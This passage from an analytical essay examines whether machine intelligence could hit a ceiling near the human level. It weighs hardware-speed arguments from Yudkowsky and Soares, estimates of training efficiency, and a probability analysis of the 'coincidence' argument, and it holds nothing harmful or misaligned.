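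His two statements fairly summarize what general principles can establish. But they don't imply that a nearby limit and a distant one are equally likely, and another part of his paper suggests that a nearby one is less likely. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the Earth, and Darwin showed that people differ little from apes. Walsh expects AI to show, similarly, that human intelligence is "nothing special". If he is right, it would be a strange coincidence for the limit to lie just above the human level. The evidence has also changed since 2016. His caution still suits political forecasting, where the best people and machines perform equally well, but it no longer suits mathematics, where AI systems have solved dozens of famous problems that no one had solved before.

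In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the companion website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that intelligence is not a single quantity and that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason why AI should "conveniently hit a wall close to the human capability range". Chimpanzee intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans still far surpass chimpanzees.

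This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the existence of limits is enough to protect the human position, but it does not show that the limits are far away. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for that from hardware, starting with the speed gap between transistors and neurons, which it says fire at most about 100 times a second. Suppose a computer needed 1,000 switching operations, one after another, to do the work of a single nerve signal. At a billion operations a second, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person and do a year's thinking in under an hour.

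The figure of 1,000 is a guess that Yudkowsky and Soares consider very generous. It covers passing on a signal but not deciding whether a neuron should fire, for which they say scientists have no agreed figure. If the whole process needed a million operations in a row, the advantage would shrink to a factor of ten, and at ten million it would disappear. The comparison also concerns only speed. Walsh points out that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. But a person who thought faster would already have the right kind of mind for it.

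Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, AI training could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. Efficiency could rise beyond the brain's, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and could learn from better material. The 100,000 figure depends heavily on the guess that the operations are equally useful. It also measures only how efficiently a mind can learn, not how well the best mind could perform.

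### Would a limit at the human level be a coincidence?

Many people who reject a human ceiling argue that the scale of possible intelligence might be very long, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were exactly at the top. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, a critic of the intelligence explosion, granted a version of this, saying it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest possible level. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers added that it would be surprising if that level were even close to the highest, though he admitted that he had no knockdown argument.

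To turn this surprise into a probability, we have to say how likely each possible position of the upper limit is. If we treat all positions as equally likely, the result depends on the scale. Suppose the best person solves one problem an hour and the best possible mind solves somewhere between 1 and 100. We could spread the probability evenly over the number of problems solved per hour or, just as reasonably, over the time each problem takes, from 60 minutes down to 0.6. A compromise is to treat every doubling of speed as equally likely.

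| What is spread evenly | Chance that the best mind is at most 10% faster than the best person | Chance that it is at most twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per hour | 0.1% | 1% |
| Doublings of speed | 2% | 15% |
| Minutes per problem | 9% | 51% |

All three methods make a close match unlikely, so the argument is fairly strong against the idea that people are almost exactly at the top. It is much weaker against the human ceiling claim, which allows some room above people. If "much more intelligent" means more than twice as fast, the probability of a human ceiling ranges from 1% to 51%, depending only on the scale.

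The length of the range matters just as much. If the best possible mind could solve at most two problems an hour, even the first method would give a 10% chance of a close match. If there were no maximum, one could not spread the probability evenly over problems per hour, because no even distribution exists over an endless range. Someone who assumes a very long range has therefore already assumed much of what the argument is supposed to show.

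A match is also no coincidence if something causes it. Water from a running tap, for example, rises in a bath until it reaches the brim. If evolution had pushed intelligence upwards in this way, we would expect people to be at the limit. The limits on food, time and skull size suggest that evolution stopped for other reasons, which is better evidence than the coincidence itself. Hutter's doubt that people are near the top and Carlsmith's list of the brain's constraints also depend on facts about animals and brains, not on an even spread.

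Deutsch's theory offers another explanation for why the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation might also be the maximum possible. If people are universal explainers, the step that made civilisation possible also took them to the highest level of generality. Chalmers has a reply that would hold even if he is wrong about how good human reasoning is. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if it reasoned no better than they did, he says, it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

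The example is extreme. Five years is about 158 million seconds, and the project involved more than thinking. It also had to build factories and wait for them to produce uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking could not have replaced. But with Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000, a team could do five years of pure thinking in under four and a half hours.
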